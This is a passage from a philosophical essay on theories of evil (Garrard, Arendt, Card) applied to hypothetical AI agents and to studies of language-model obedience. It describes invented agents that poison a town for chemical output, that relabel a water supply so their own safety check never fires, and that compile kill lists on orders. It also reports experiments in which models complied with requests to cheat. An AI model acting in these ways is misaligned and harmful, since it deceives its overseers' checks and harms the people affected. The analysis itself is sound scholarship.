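The faintly concerned agent is a problem for Garrard's account. It does exactly what the indifferent agent does, to the same people and for the same tiny gain. But it gives human welfare some weight, so it hasn't silenced anything, and on her account it does no evil. Luke Russell and Todd Calder make this objection with the example of John, who is slightly inclined to rescue the drowning child but lets the child die to keep his clothes clean. It is hard to believe that John does no evil just because he is slightly inclined to help.

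Garrard could answer that faint concern makes a difference in other cases. If Q had also achieved 10 units, the faintly concerned agent would have chosen it, while the indifferent agent would have had no preference. In SIDE EFFECT, a faintly concerned agent would fit a filter that cost nothing, while an indifferent one might not. This difference is real and could benefit the town, but it helps no one once the agent has chosen P, and it can't be what separates the gravest wrongs from lesser ones.

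The obvious fix is to require only that the agent have too little concern, rather than none. Kramer's heartlessness seems to work this way, since we would call John heartless. Daniel Haybron, whom Hazlett quotes, describes evil people as "not aligned with the good to a morally significant extent", which would also cover John if it applied to single acts. But someone then has to say how much concern is enough, and the theory loses the clear boundary that silencing gave it.

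The concerned agent isn't virtuous either. It gives welfare more weight than the other agents do, but enough chemical output can still outweigh the harm. If plan P achieved 11 units instead of 10, the agent would score it at 10, which beats Q, so it would choose P and hurt people. But for someone to whom the victims' lives silence the goal, the extra output would be no reason at all to harm them. A barrier of Morton's kind would rule out P and R before the agent scored anything, which is a different design from a large w.

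### Something missing or something added

The malicious agent poses the opposite problem, because what is wrong with it doesn't look like an absence. Formosa describes a torturer, Sade, who tortures his victims for the thrill of hearing them scream. Sade also feels the ordinary barriers against torture, and part of his pleasure comes from breaking them. He is a clear case of evil even though nothing is silent in him.

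Garrard has a partial answer, which is that the malicious agent in the table treats suffering as a reason to go on, and so it too fails to see suffering as a reason to stop. Formosa's Sade is harder to fit into this account, because he does feel the pull of the reasons against what he is doing. Kramer avoids the problem by listing sadism separately, and Hazlett avoids it by treating inversion and indifference as two varieties of wickedness.

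A much older dispute about evil in the broad sense concerned the same point. Plotinus and the Neoplatonists held that evil is a privation, meaning a lack of some good, rather than a thing in its own right. In their view, disease is a lack of health and sin is a lack of virtue. Augustine adopted this view after giving up Manichaeism, which taught that a good God and a Prince of Darkness fight an endless war. If evil is only a lack, a good God did not create it, although one can still ask why he allows it.

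Calder and other critics object that some evils are more than the absence of something good. A patient under general anaesthetic feels no pleasure but is not in pain, so pain must be more than the absence of pleasure. Similarly, a sadist lacks kindness, but she also wants her victims to suffer. In the table, the privation theory suits the indifferent agent, whose weight for human welfare is zero where it should be positive. It does not suit the malicious agent, whose weight is negative, because wanting people to suffer is more than failing to care about them. Defenders of the theory have published replies, but the objection seems right about malice at least, and a theory of evil that covers both agents probably needs two parts.

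### Whether a machine can lack a restraint it never had

Morton's barriers are ones that *ought* to have been in place. Most people who kill without a qualm once had some inhibition against it, or could have acquired one. A system that has only ranked plans by chemical output may never have had such an inhibition, and it isn't obvious that it ought to have had one.

Medieval philosophers faced a similar question about when a missing capacity is an evil. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the absence theory, every missing capacity is an evil, including a rock's inability to pass through walls. The privation theory adds Aristotle's idea that what is good for a thing depends on its kind. A dog that can't stand upright isn't defective, but a dog born blind is, even though it never had sight. So whether a missing restraint is an evil depends on whether a thing of that kind should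 have one, not on whether it ever did.

An AI system's kind is hard to identify. If its makers' purpose sets the standard, then an agent built only to maximise output may be an excellent example of its kind, and an autonomous weapon built to kill without hesitation lacks nothing. This reading implies that a machine has less wrong with it when its makers' intentions are worse, which can't be what Morton means.

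A better standard is based on what the system can do. Anything with the power to poison a town ought to have some barrier against doing so, whatever its makers wanted. By that standard, the agent in SIDE EFFECT lacks something it ought to have, like a car built without brakes. But nobody thinks the car is evil. When we say it ought to have had brakes, we are criticising the manufacturer. Calling the agent's act evil would mean that the agent itself ought to have held back, which makes sense only if it can have obligations. Descartes would have denied that it can, because he thought that only human souls, and in particular human wills, have purposes they can fall short of.

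Morton, reviewing Peter Brian Barry's *Evil and Moral Psychology*, notices a related tension in the popular image of the evil person, who is like both a shark and an ingenious opponent, even though we blame calculating opponents but not sharks. Bostrom's sand-counter would resemble both, since it would be as calculating as any human enemy and might have no more capacity for restraint than a shark. Barry's definition of an evil person includes someone who "should have known better", but it is as hard to say whether that could be true of the sand-counter as it is to say whether the sand-counter ought to have had a barrier.

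Garrard's theory has a version of the problem in its wording. Strictly, a psychological silencer takes away the force of another consideration, which must therefore have had some force to begin with. If a man ignores a drowning child because he is wearing his best suit, but would have waded in wearing old clothes, his concern for the suit has silenced the child's need. A man who would have walked past in any clothes hasn't silenced anything, because the child never mattered to him, yet it would be perverse to judge him less harshly. Garrard's later description of the evildoer as "blind and deaf" to the reasons against his act covers both men. It also covers a machine to which human welfare has never mattered, provided that those reasons apply to the machine.

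The case is different for a system that once had a restraint. An agent might learn in training to drop any plan that would kill people, then spend months learning to raise a plant's output. In those months it might pick up the habit of recording the town's water supply as a "downstream condition", so that its check for deaths never finds any. It would then have a learned procedure for deliberating without a barrier it once had, which closely matches the wording of Morton's definition. The habit would serve the same function as the violent man's contempt for aftershave. We could say that the agent had lost a restraint without first settling what AI systems in general ought to be like.

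## Arendt: evil done without thinking

The invented agent that files a town's water supply under "downstream condition" has a human counterpart in Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Eichmann apologised for his clumsy speech and said that officialese was his only language. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt took the remark seriously in her report on the trial, *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She thought that he could speak only in clichés, and that the clichés shielded him from reality. She called this thoughtlessness, and believed it could do more damage than all the evil instincts people may have.

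### From radical evil to banality

Arendt, who was Jewish and had fled Nazi Germany, at first held a different view. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she called the evil of the camps "radical", a word she took from Kant but used differently. She linked this evil to "the invention of a system in which all men are equally superfluous", in a passage quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Totalitarian Puzzle*.

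Being superfluous in this sense is worse than being exploited or hated. A slave owner needs his slaves, and a man who hates his enemy at least thinks the enemy matters. In the camps, on Arendt's account, nothing about a person made any difference, and the murderers regarded even themselves as superfluous. The regime first stripped people of their legal rights, whatever they had or hadn't done. It then made conscience useless, as when the Nazis let a Greek mother choose which of her three children they would kill. Finally, it wore away individuality until the inmates merely reacted.

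Arendt already doubted in 1951 that greed, resentment, cowardice or any other familiar motive could explain such a system. After the trial, she changed her mind about whether the evil had any depth. Her friend Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, read the new book with what the Los Angeles Review of Books describes as "shocked outrage", and wrote to tell her so. She replied in July 1963 that evil is never radical, "only extreme", and is neither deep nor demonic. She added that it can lay waste to the whole world because it spreads over the surface like a fungus.

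Arendt believed that the two ideas were inconsistent and that she had given up the older one. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Arendt After Jerusalem*, thinks they are consistent. They do seem to describe different things, since superfluousness is what the system did to people and banality is a trait of one man who helped run it.

### What Arendt claimed about Eichmann

Arendt wrote that Eichmann had no motives at all "except for an extraordinary diligence in looking out for his personal advancement". She contrasted him with Iago and Macbeth, both of whom McGinn counts as evil, and said he would never have murdered a superior to get his job. In her view, he "merely, to put the matter colloquially, never realized what he was doing."

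Arendt also wrote that in principle Eichmann knew quite well what it was all about, though that sentence taken alone suggests ignorance. He knew that the people he put on trains would die, and putting them there was his job. But he couldn't look at anything from another person's point of view. In Vienna in 1938 he set up an "assembly line" for the papers that Jews needed to leave Austria. He invited Jewish officials from Berlin to inspect it, and they were appalled. A man went in with a shop or a bank account, passed from counter to counter, and came out with only a passport and an order to leave the country within two weeks or go to a concentration camp. Eichmann remembered this as a time when he and the Jews were "pulling together" because, as he saw it, they wished to emigrate and he was there to help. Decades later he spent months explaining to the Jewish policeman who questioned him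 why it wasn't his fault that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel.

Arendt insisted that thoughtlessness is "by no means identical with stupidity", and Eichmann was good at organising and negotiating. She reserved the word "thinking" for something more reflective. In essays from the last decade of her life, she described it as a silent conversation with oneself, an idea she took from Socrates. Someone who thinks in this way may refuse to commit a murder because he would have to live with himself as a murderer. Thinking loosens the hold of the rules he already has, without supplying others, and so makes room for judgment, which Luban explains as the ability to tell right from wrong without deducing it from a rule. Arendt's example of good judgment was Anton Schmid, a German sergeant who rescued 250 Jews over several months, until the Nazis caught and executed him.

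In 1971 Arendt defined the banality of evil as evil deeds on a gigantic scale that nobody could trace to "any particularity of wickedness, pathology, or ideological conviction in the doer". She meant the phrase more narrowly than readers have often assumed. Butler (2014), in *Hannah Arendt's challenge to Adolf Eichmann*, points out that Arendt thought Eichmann's crime exceptional, if not unprecedented. "Banal" described Eichmann himself and meant that he was shallow. Arendt didn't think that everyone has an Eichmann inside them, and she didn't extend the description to all Nazis. She described the defendants in a later trial of Auschwitz staff as monsters and attributed some of their crimes to sadism.

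Arendt thought Eichmann was guilty. His lawyer called him a tiny cog in the machine. Arendt answered that this was like a criminal pointing to the crime statistics and saying somebody had to commit the day's offences. At the end of the book she wrote the speech she wished the judges had made, in which they tell Eichmann that "in politics obedience and support are the same" and that he must hang.

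It is hard to see how someone can deserve to hang for an inability. The philosopher Christoph Menke, in an essay excerpted in Public Seminar (2015), presents this as a dilemma for the law. Courts assume that a normal defendant can judge his own conduct, and they excuse the rare one who can't. Eichmann was normal and still couldn't judge his own conduct, because under National Socialism the ability to judge for oneself had become an unlikely exception.

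In the speech she imagines, Arendt avoids the problem by looking "only" at what Eichmann did, not at his inner life. Her admiration for Schmid suggests a better answer. If Schmid, an ordinary German sergeant, could see that the killing was wrong, then ordinary people still had the capacity to judge, and Eichmann was at fault for never using his. Luban reads her this way, arguing that for Arendt a broken moral compass is a defect of character and a ground for blame.

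### Whether Eichmann fits the description

The judges in Jerusalem agreed with Arendt that Eichmann's talk was empty, but they thought he was using it to hide something hideous. Arendt replied that, despite his poor memory, he used the same stock phrases word for word in his memoirs, to the police and in court. This is weak evidence that he was hiding nothing, because a man who had rehearsed a defence would also repeat himself, and so would a fanatic.

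In the last days of the war Eichmann told his men that he would jump into his grave laughing, because having the deaths of five million Jews on his conscience gave him "extraordinary satisfaction". Arendt also had to explain away this famous remark, and she put it down to bragging. Eichmann did brag, and falsely claimed to have invented both the ghetto system and the plan to ship Europe's Jews to Madagascar. But people usually boast about things they are proud of, so even as a boast the remark suggests that he was proud of the deaths.

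Later historians had more evidence than Arendt did. David Cesarani, in a biography published in 2004, described a man who absorbed the SS's picture of Jews as a racial enemy and became a willing organiser of genocide. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*. According to The American Interest (2014), she found essays by Eichmann in mislabelled files and pieced together scattered transcripts of his conversations in Argentina with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi. Eichmann told friends in the 1950s that he had not merely taken orders, and that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed 10.3 million Jews. Stangneth concluded that he had played the part of a dull official at his trial. Arendt had seen only a small part of this material, including seventy pages of notes that Eichmann made before the interviews.

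Stangneth's evidence seems to refute the claim that Eichmann had no ideological conviction. It is weaker evidence against the claim that he couldn't see things from anyone else's standpoint, since a fanatic can also rely on stock phrases. Arendt recorded that Eichmann called himself an "idealist", meaning a man ready to sacrifice everybody to his idea, even his own father. She took this as another empty phrase, but he may have meant it.

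Eichmann's behaviour in 1944 also counts against Arendt's account. Late that summer, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered a halt to the deportation of Jews, and the court found that Eichmann had disobeyed some of Himmler's orders or carried them out reluctantly. Arendt replied that in a state where murder was the rule, an order to stop was a suspicious exception, so a man who followed the rule would resist it. The simpler explanation is that he wanted the deportations to continue.

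Todd Calder, whose theory of evil requires a bad motive, argued instead in a 2003 article that people who look banal are deceiving themselves. A self-deceiver avoids asking questions whose answers he would dislike, turns his attention elsewhere and tells himself a more flattering story. He must partly know the truth to avoid it, so his failure to think is something he does. On this view he only seems banal, because he has the desires that make an act evil but they are hidden even from him.

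The two views are hard to tell apart from outside, because both would lead us to expect clichés. One detail in Arendt's report seems to favour hers. Eichmann's guilty conscience was about having once slapped the head of Vienna's Jewish community, for which he had apologised in front of his staff. He seems to have had no sense of proportion. But someone who can't bear to think about murder might also find it easier to regret a slap.

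If Stangneth is right, Arendt was wrong about Eichmann, but other people might still be able to do great evil in the way she described. Psychologists were testing something close to that possibility during the trial.

### Milgram's volunteers

Stanley Milgram began his experiments at Yale in 1961. He told each volunteer that the study was about memory and assigned him the role of "teacher". An actor played the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of thirty switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and carried labels such as "Danger: Severe Shock". The shocks weren't real. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram then varied the setup, using 40 volunteers in each of the conditions below.

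| Condition | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall at 300 volts | 65% |
| Learner's protests audible through the wall | 63% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives instructions by telephone | 21% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switches while the volunteer helps | 93% |
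| Teacher may choose any voltage | 3% |

Malice can't explain these numbers. When the volunteers could choose the voltage, only one in 40 chose the highest. The most obedient were those who helped while someone else gave the shocks. Their position was the most like Eichmann's, since he arranged killings that other people carried out. Milgram's results suggest that people are less reluctant when they are further from the act, but Arendt quotes Eichmann's judges as saying that in such crimes responsibility generally increases with distance from the man who uses the fatal instrument.

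But Milgram's volunteers weren't thoughtless in Arendt's sense. Many sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, so they noticed that something was wrong. Milgram believed that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram misread his own experiment, and that the volunteers continued because they identified with the scientific project and believed it was worthwhile. They note that in Jerry Burger's later partial replication, nobody carried on after hearing the experimenter's fourth reply, the only one that is plainly an order, whereas appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better. Many of Milgram's volunteers also told him afterwards that they had been glad to help science. Haslam and Reicher draw on Cesarani's biography to read Eichmann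 the same way, as a man who believed in the cause and used his initiative to advance it.

If they are right, people like this do think about what they are doing, up to a point, and believe it is good. A volunteer who trusts scientists has better reasons than a Nazi. The experiments also lasted only about an hour, the experimenter said the shocks would cause no lasting damage, and some volunteers doubted the shocks were real. Milgram's results are therefore good evidence that ordinary people will do what they believe is serious harm without wanting it, but much weaker evidence that people can spend years organising murder without either conviction or reflection.

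### Could the agent in ORDERS be thoughtless?

The agent in ORDERS, which would have acted differently if given different instructions, is much like Eichmann as Arendt described him. She granted that in better circumstances he would probably never have come before a criminal court.

Planning and problem-solving don't count as thinking in Arendt's sense, since Eichmann did both well. The agent does both when it works out who the regime's opponents are and arranges their deaths. If it can do nothing more than this, it isn't at fault for failing to think, because it lacks the ability. Arendt's charge of thoughtlessness would then apply to people, starting with the official.

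Suppose instead that the agent can reason about its acts. When someone shows it a similar order from a history book, it explains what the order meant for the victims and concludes that the officials should have refused. It then receives its own order and compiles the list without asking whether it should refuse. Arendt made a similar charge against Eichmann, that he was able to think about what he was doing and didn't.

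Fluent moral talk is poor evidence that an agent can think in Arendt's sense. Eichmann claimed to have lived by Kant's moral philosophy, and he could state its central principle roughly correctly. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can produce such statements on any subject. Stronger evidence would be that the agent's reasoning changes what it does, particularly when an order is given in bland or unfamiliar words. An agent that refuses to "kill" dissidents but agrees to "process" them, when both orders mean the same thing, has only learned which words to refuse.

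Or the agent might consider the order in detail from the victims' standpoint and then carry it out. Arendt's description wouldn't fit this agent, because it would have done the thinking that Eichmann failed to do. It would be closer to Garrard's evildoer, who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't treat this as a reason to stop.

Arendt wrote that in politics, which "is not like the nursery", obedience and support are the same. She was speaking of adults, who can withhold their support, so her remark doesn't necessarily condemn an agent that can't think. A machine that can't refuse an order doesn't support it in the way that Eichmann did.

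### Language models under dishonest orders

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compares how people and language models respond to the same bad instructions. The researchers used a standard test of honesty in which someone reports the results of ten die rolls and earns one US cent for each point reported. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would do the reporting. Another 975 people served as human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. The machine agents were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

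Nearly all the agents, human and machine, followed honest instructions, but they differed on instructions such as "please cheat for the maximum". *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that 42% of the human agents complied with fully dishonest requests, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a second task, the agent reported someone's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and 26% of people and 61% of GPT-4's runs complied with such requests. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so it wasn't due to people writing differently for machines. In a further test with the die rolls, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%.

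These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the stakes were pennies, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to an order to kill. Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a person who cheats for someone else has to see himself as dishonest, while a machine doesn't. This is close to Arendt's idea that a thinking person must live with himself. But the experiment measured only behavior. Some of the people who refused may have reflected on the request, and others may just have felt uneasy.

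The team also tried adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls did more than a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, and it worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to sway. Even the explicit ban usually didn't eliminate compliance with requests to cheat. Arendt wouldn't have been reassured if it had, because a model that stops cheating when told to is still following orders. She thought the few Germans who resisted had relied on their own judgment in a society where the old rules had stopped working.

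Milgram was mainly interested in who gives the order. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) varied this in an experiment where pairs of AI agents played people of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a bishop and a priest. One agent asked the other for something that a model ought to refuse. All six models tested complied more often when the request came from the senior character, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5, for example, complied 7.4% of the time with a superior and 5.2% with a subordinate.

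Both the compliance rate and the effect of rank are small compared with Milgram's figures. Some of the requests were also mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. Vijjini and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether an agent had complied, and human annotators agreed with it in about 80% of cases, so its error rate was larger than the effect. Those errors could have produced the effect only if they depended on the requester's rank. In each model family they compared, the gap between ranks was smaller in the larger model. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to defer to rank at all, it complied less than 1% of the time with either rank.

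In 2023, Gati Aher and colleagues imitated Milgram's experiment more directly by having GPT models play his volunteers. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models gave a stranger escalating shocks when an authority told them to. This may show only that the models can portray people convincingly. Milgram's experiment is among the most famous in psychology, and a model trained on accounts of it could reproduce the volunteers' behavior.

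Yehia and colleagues deliberately built deference into their agents, which move around a simulated town and have to decide when to break traffic rules, for instance to escape a fire. Before breaking a rule, an agent checks whether doing so is necessary and proportionate and whether there is an alternative, then scores how legitimate it would be. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent obeys the rule. But an instruction from a traffic officer overrides even a high score. This is sensible at a junction, where the officer can probably see more than the driver. In ORDERS, the same design would let the agent use something like judgment to conclude that it ought to refuse the official, but would still make it obey him.

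### An excuse not to think

Some writers apply Arendt's idea to the people who use AI rather than to the machines. *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (Carnegie Council, 2023) raises the worry that machines that sound confident encourage people to do as they are told without question. An AI system can also give its users plausible deniability, much as a firm hires consultants to justify something it would rather not defend. The article borrows the term "moral outsourcing" from the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury for the habit of describing an algorithm as if it were a person and then blaming it, which she notes nobody does with a racist toaster.

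The other half of the research by Köbis and colleagues supports this. When people reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they had to write rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, honesty fell to about 75%. It fell to about half when they trained the machine by choosing among sets of example reports, and to about 15% when they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The payoffs were the same throughout, but the methods differed in how explicitly a person had to state the lie.

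The people who turned the dial may not have been thoughtless. They had an idea of what "maximize profit" would lead to, and many may have liked the dial because it let them avoid saying so. They seem more like Calder's self-deceivers than Arendt's Eichmann. An official who asks an AI system to "reduce the threat from opposition networks" could be doing the same, and if the system is as compliant as the four models in the experiment, neither the official nor the system would have to mention killing anyone.

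The Carnegie Council article also returns to radical evil, arguing that much AI development aims to make human effort redundant. This stretches Arendt's idea, because someone who loses a job to a machine still has legal rights and a conscience. The article also concedes that AI systems are not analogous to gas chambers. But Arendt did connect automation with mass murder. In the postscript to her book on Eichmann, she wrote that people in "the automated economy of a not-too-distant future" might be tempted to exterminate everyone whose intelligence fell below a certain level.

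## Card: evil as inexcusable, intolerable harm

Kekes, Calder, Garrard and Arendt all think that whether an act is evil depends at least partly on the state of mind of the person who does it. The philosopher Claudia Card looks first at what happens to the victims. In *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002), she defines evil without mentioning motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted her theory to focus on relieving victims' suffering rather than on understanding the people who cause it.

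Card came to the subject from the theory of justice, where she found "injustice" almost an understatement for extreme cases such as slavery. She had also been close to violence. Brooks (2010) reports in *Booksmart*, a profile for the university's news service, that someone murdered one of Card's students on campus in her second year of teaching, and that another student became infamous two years later for his part in bombing a university building.

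### Starting from atrocities

Card's *Preface and acknowledgements* (2010), which opens her second book on evil, lists atrocities from her lifetime, including Auschwitz, Stalin's gulags, apartheid, the killing fields of Cambodia and the rise of factory farming. According to UW–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001), she built her theory on such cases because they are indisputably evil, philosophers had neglected them, and the main elements of evil are easier to see in them than in smaller wrongs.

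The choice of examples affects a theory of evil. Starting with a sadistic killer draws attention to the killer's pleasure. One of Card's examples is the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease developed. The doctors seem to have wanted data, but under a theory that begins with the victims, the study can be evil even if the doctors didn't hate them.

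In *Genocide and Social Death*, Card (2003) complains that philosophers writing about war have thought mostly about perpetrators and decision-makers, and less about the civilians who make up most of the victims and survivors.

### The 2002 definition

In *The Atrocity Paradigm*, an evil is a harm that meets three conditions:

1. It is reasonably foreseeable.
2. Someone culpably inflicts, tolerates, aggravates or maintains it.
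3. It deprives others, or seriously risks depriving them, of the basics of a tolerable life or a decent death.

The first condition concerns what somebody could reasonably have been expected to foresee, so a person who never thought about the danger can still meet it. The second covers people who let the harm continue or made it worse, as well as whoever started it.

The third depends on intolerable harm, which Card defines as harm that makes a life not worth living from the standpoint of the person living it. Her examples include severe physical or mental suffering and the loss of food, clean water, sleep, shelter or contact with other people. By contrast, Card thinks unfair pay differences among people with high salaries are unjust but not evil, because they make nobody's life unbearable.

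Card also counts social death as an intolerable harm, a term from Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. People suffer social death when they lose the relationships and traditions that give their lives meaning. A government can inflict it without killing anyone, for example by taking a group's children away and raising them in another culture. Card believes that social death is central to genocide and questions the assumption that physical death must be worse.

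Taken literally, this standard could excuse a torturer whose victim was unusually resilient and still found life worth living. Card avoids this by treating "tolerable" as normative. A harm is intolerable if nobody should have to suffer it, however well a particular person bears it.

### From "culpable" to "inexcusable"

In *Confronting Evils* (2010), Card revised her theory to deal with atrocities that many people commit together. She redefined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". Culpability belongs to particular agents, and in a large collective wrong each of them may be only slightly at fault. Card told Brooks that an institution's rules may be inexcusable even when the people who follow them are not fully to blame.

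For Card, a deed or practice is inexcusable only if there is no "morally appropriate and defensible reason" in its favour, according to a passage quoted in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?* (Beit-Arie, 2024). Greed and fear may explain a deed, but they don't count morally in its favour. She doesn't accept ordinary human weakness as a good excuse either.

One of Card's hard cases is a choice between enslaving prisoners of war and killing them. She says that someone who chooses slavery as the lesser horror may be excusably tolerating an evil. But if the choice is excusable, it is hard to see how the slavery still meets a definition that requires an inexcusable wrong. Perhaps whoever left only those two options committed the inexcusable wrong.

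### Wrongdoing without malice

Card's theory doesn't require anyone to want the harm. She told UW–Madison that the wrongdoing behind an evil can be "negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference". She adds that when the wrongdoing is intentional, the wrongdoer can have some other aim, as long as they are willing to inflict intolerable harm in pursuing it.

In the 1930s, Stalin's government took grain from the peasants to trade for industrial materials, and millions of them starved. Some critics deny that this famine was genocide, because Stalin wanted the grain and not the deaths. The genocide scholar Israel Charny replies that Stalin foresaw the deaths, and that this is enough to make it genocide. On Card's definition, the famine was an evil whether or not it was genocide.

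The wrongdoer may not even have to foresee how far the harm will spread. Card discusses the British and American colonists who gave Native Americans blankets infected with smallpox. Nobody could have predicted the course of the epidemics, but she writes that one might argue that people who did such things already knew enough to see that they were doing evil.

This breadth is a problem in the case of Dave, the grieving drunk driver. The danger was foreseeable and he had no excuse, so Card's definition makes the five deaths an evil, a verdict many people would resist. She can soften the verdict by pointing out that it doesn't make Dave an evil person. Reviewing *Confronting Evils*, Perring (2012) observes that Card doesn't assess people as evil and rejects any division of humanity into the good and the evil.

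For Card, evil does not require malice, but someone must still be responsible for the harm. After an AI disaster, she would therefore ask who could have foreseen the harm and whether they had an excuse.

### The system, the developer and the deployer

The harm in MISTAKE and SIDE EFFECT is clearly intolerable. Neither case includes much detail about the people involved, so the table lists facts that would excuse each party and facts that would not. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use.

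| Case | Party | Has an excuse if | Lacks one if |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISTAKE | System | Nothing in its data pointed to a faulty line | It is a moral agent and ignored readings that showed the line overheating |
| MISTAKE | Developer | It tested the controller on damaged lines and told buyers about its limits | It removed a safety margin to make the product look more efficient |
| MISTAKE | Deployer | It inspected the line on schedule and the fault was undetectable | It had put off inspections for years |
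| SIDE EFFECT | System | It is not a moral agent, so blame doesn't apply to it at all | It is a moral agent, because it knew about the poisoning |
| SIDE EFFECT | Developer | It tested for this behaviour carefully and found none | It knew that the system ignores whatever its target leaves out, and sold it anyway |
| SIDE EFFECT | Deployer | It set limits on waste and had good reason to think the system would obey them | It set a target for output, put no limit on waste and never looked at the agent's plans |

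The deaths in MISTAKE are an evil if at least one party has no excuse. Otherwise they are a terrible accident, however many people die. The party without an excuse needn't have known about this particular line. A power company knows that old lines fail and that hospitals depend on them, so it can foresee that skipping inspections may kill someone.

In SIDE EFFECT the agent does foresee the harm, and more chemical output is no moral reason to poison a town. On Card's account, we don't need to know whether the agent desired that harm, a question Calder's account left open. If the agent can do wrong at all, it was willing to inflict intolerable harm while aiming at something else, and what it did is evil.

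If the agent can't do wrong, its knowledge of the poisoning counts only as far as people had access to it. Suppose the agent logged its plan, including the effect on the river, and the company kept the log but nobody opened it. The company could then have learned of the danger by reading its own records. The developer would also struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 had described systems that would sacrifice whatever their goals left out. The developer only had to foresee this kind of harm, not the particular town it would affect.

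An AI disaster can therefore be an evil in Card's sense even if the AI system has done nothing wrong, because the people who built or used it may have committed the inexcusable wrong. But it is hard to decide how far back to look for that wrong. Calder (2022), in *Evil and Feminist Ethics*, argues that Card's theory fails to separate doing evil from being complicit in it, and so counts some merely wrongful acts as evil. An example might be a salesman who heard a rumour about the system's tests and sold it to the plant anyway.

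### Evil institutions

In NO SINGLE CAUSE, there is no obvious wrongdoer to start from, because each of the systems that set wages, rents and prices acts acceptably when judged alone.

Card's account of evil institutions is designed for harms of this general kind. She uses "institution" to mean a social practice rather than an organisation. A practice is evil if its normal or correct operation foreseeably leads to intolerable harm, without justification or moral excuse. A hospital doesn't become an evil institution because a nurse poisons patients, since poisoning isn't part of how hospitals normally work. Slavery, however, harms people even when everyone follows its rules.

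Card's former teacher John Rawls wrote that unjust laws and institutions must be reformed or abolished, however efficient they are, but conceded that he had probably put this too strongly. Card thinks the claim shouldn't be controversial if it is limited to evils. Condemning a practice is different from condemning everyone in it. Perring notes that Card doesn't regard all the individuals in an evil institution as culpable, and that a group may do evil even if none of its members is notably malicious.

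Beit-Arie tests the 2010 definition on another harm that has no single culprit, the rising seas and worsening storms that human emissions cause. Emissions are widely known to have these effects, so the harm is foreseeable. Some people on coasts and islands die, while others permanently lose their homes and the communities that gave their lives meaning, a loss Beit-Arie compares to social death. The harm is also inexcusable, because the benefits of cheap flights and same-day delivery don't justify it.

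That last step is the weakest, because emissions also come from growing food and heating homes. Beit-Arie accepts that not every activity that produces emissions is inexcusable, and directs the charge at people's continued reliance on things they could easily do without. The charge is therefore more about failing to change course than about the emissions themselves.

The same reasoning applies to NO SINGLE CAUSE. Losing food and shelter is an intolerable harm, and it comes from the systems' normal operation, since none has malfunctioned. Whether the harm is foreseeable changes over time. In the first months, perhaps nobody could have predicted how the systems would interact. After a year of evictions and hunger, anyone could, and lower prices for other customers would hardly justify the harm. Letting the systems run unsupervised might then become an evil, even though none of them had changed.

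The two versions of Card's definition can give different results in this case. Under the 2002 wording, someone has to be culpable for at least tolerating the harm, such as a regulator who could step in but doesn't. In 2010, Card allowed that people can suffer intolerable harm from an indefensible practice "even though no one is culpable". If no regulator could act and no firm could change the outcome alone, the practice might still be an evil under the 2010 version.

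The problem with this extension is that it judges the rule rather than anyone's conduct, since calling a rule inexcusable means that there is no good moral reason for it. There is no good moral reason for a hurricane either, so the difference must be that people make practices and can change them together, even when none of them can do so alone. Card seems to have this in mind, since Beit-Arie reads her as tying responsibility to a general failure to prevent or reduce the harm. But this responsibility is much weaker than the kind that makes a negligent company blameworthy.

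### The dispute over marriage

Card (1996), in *Against Marriage and Motherhood*, challenged the campaign for same-sex marriage and argued that the state should not define people's intimate unions at all. She went further in *The Atrocity Paradigm*, where her test for evil institutions led her to classify the institutions of marriage and motherhood as evils, a conclusion that many readers reject.

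Her argument about marriage concerns domestic violence. Marriage gives people incentives to stay in broken relationships and makes it harder to leave. It also gives an abuser almost unlimited access to the victim, and makes some abuse difficult to detect or prove. The abuse is therefore a foreseeable result of how marriage normally works. Card sees no justification for it, because society could replace marriage with something less dangerous, such as fixed-term contracts that both partners must agree to renew.

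Calder replies that an institution is evil only if intolerable harm is an essential part of it. Suffering and the loss of social vitality are essential to genocide. Many marriages contain no spousal abuse, so abuse is not essential to marriage, and marriage is not an evil institution.

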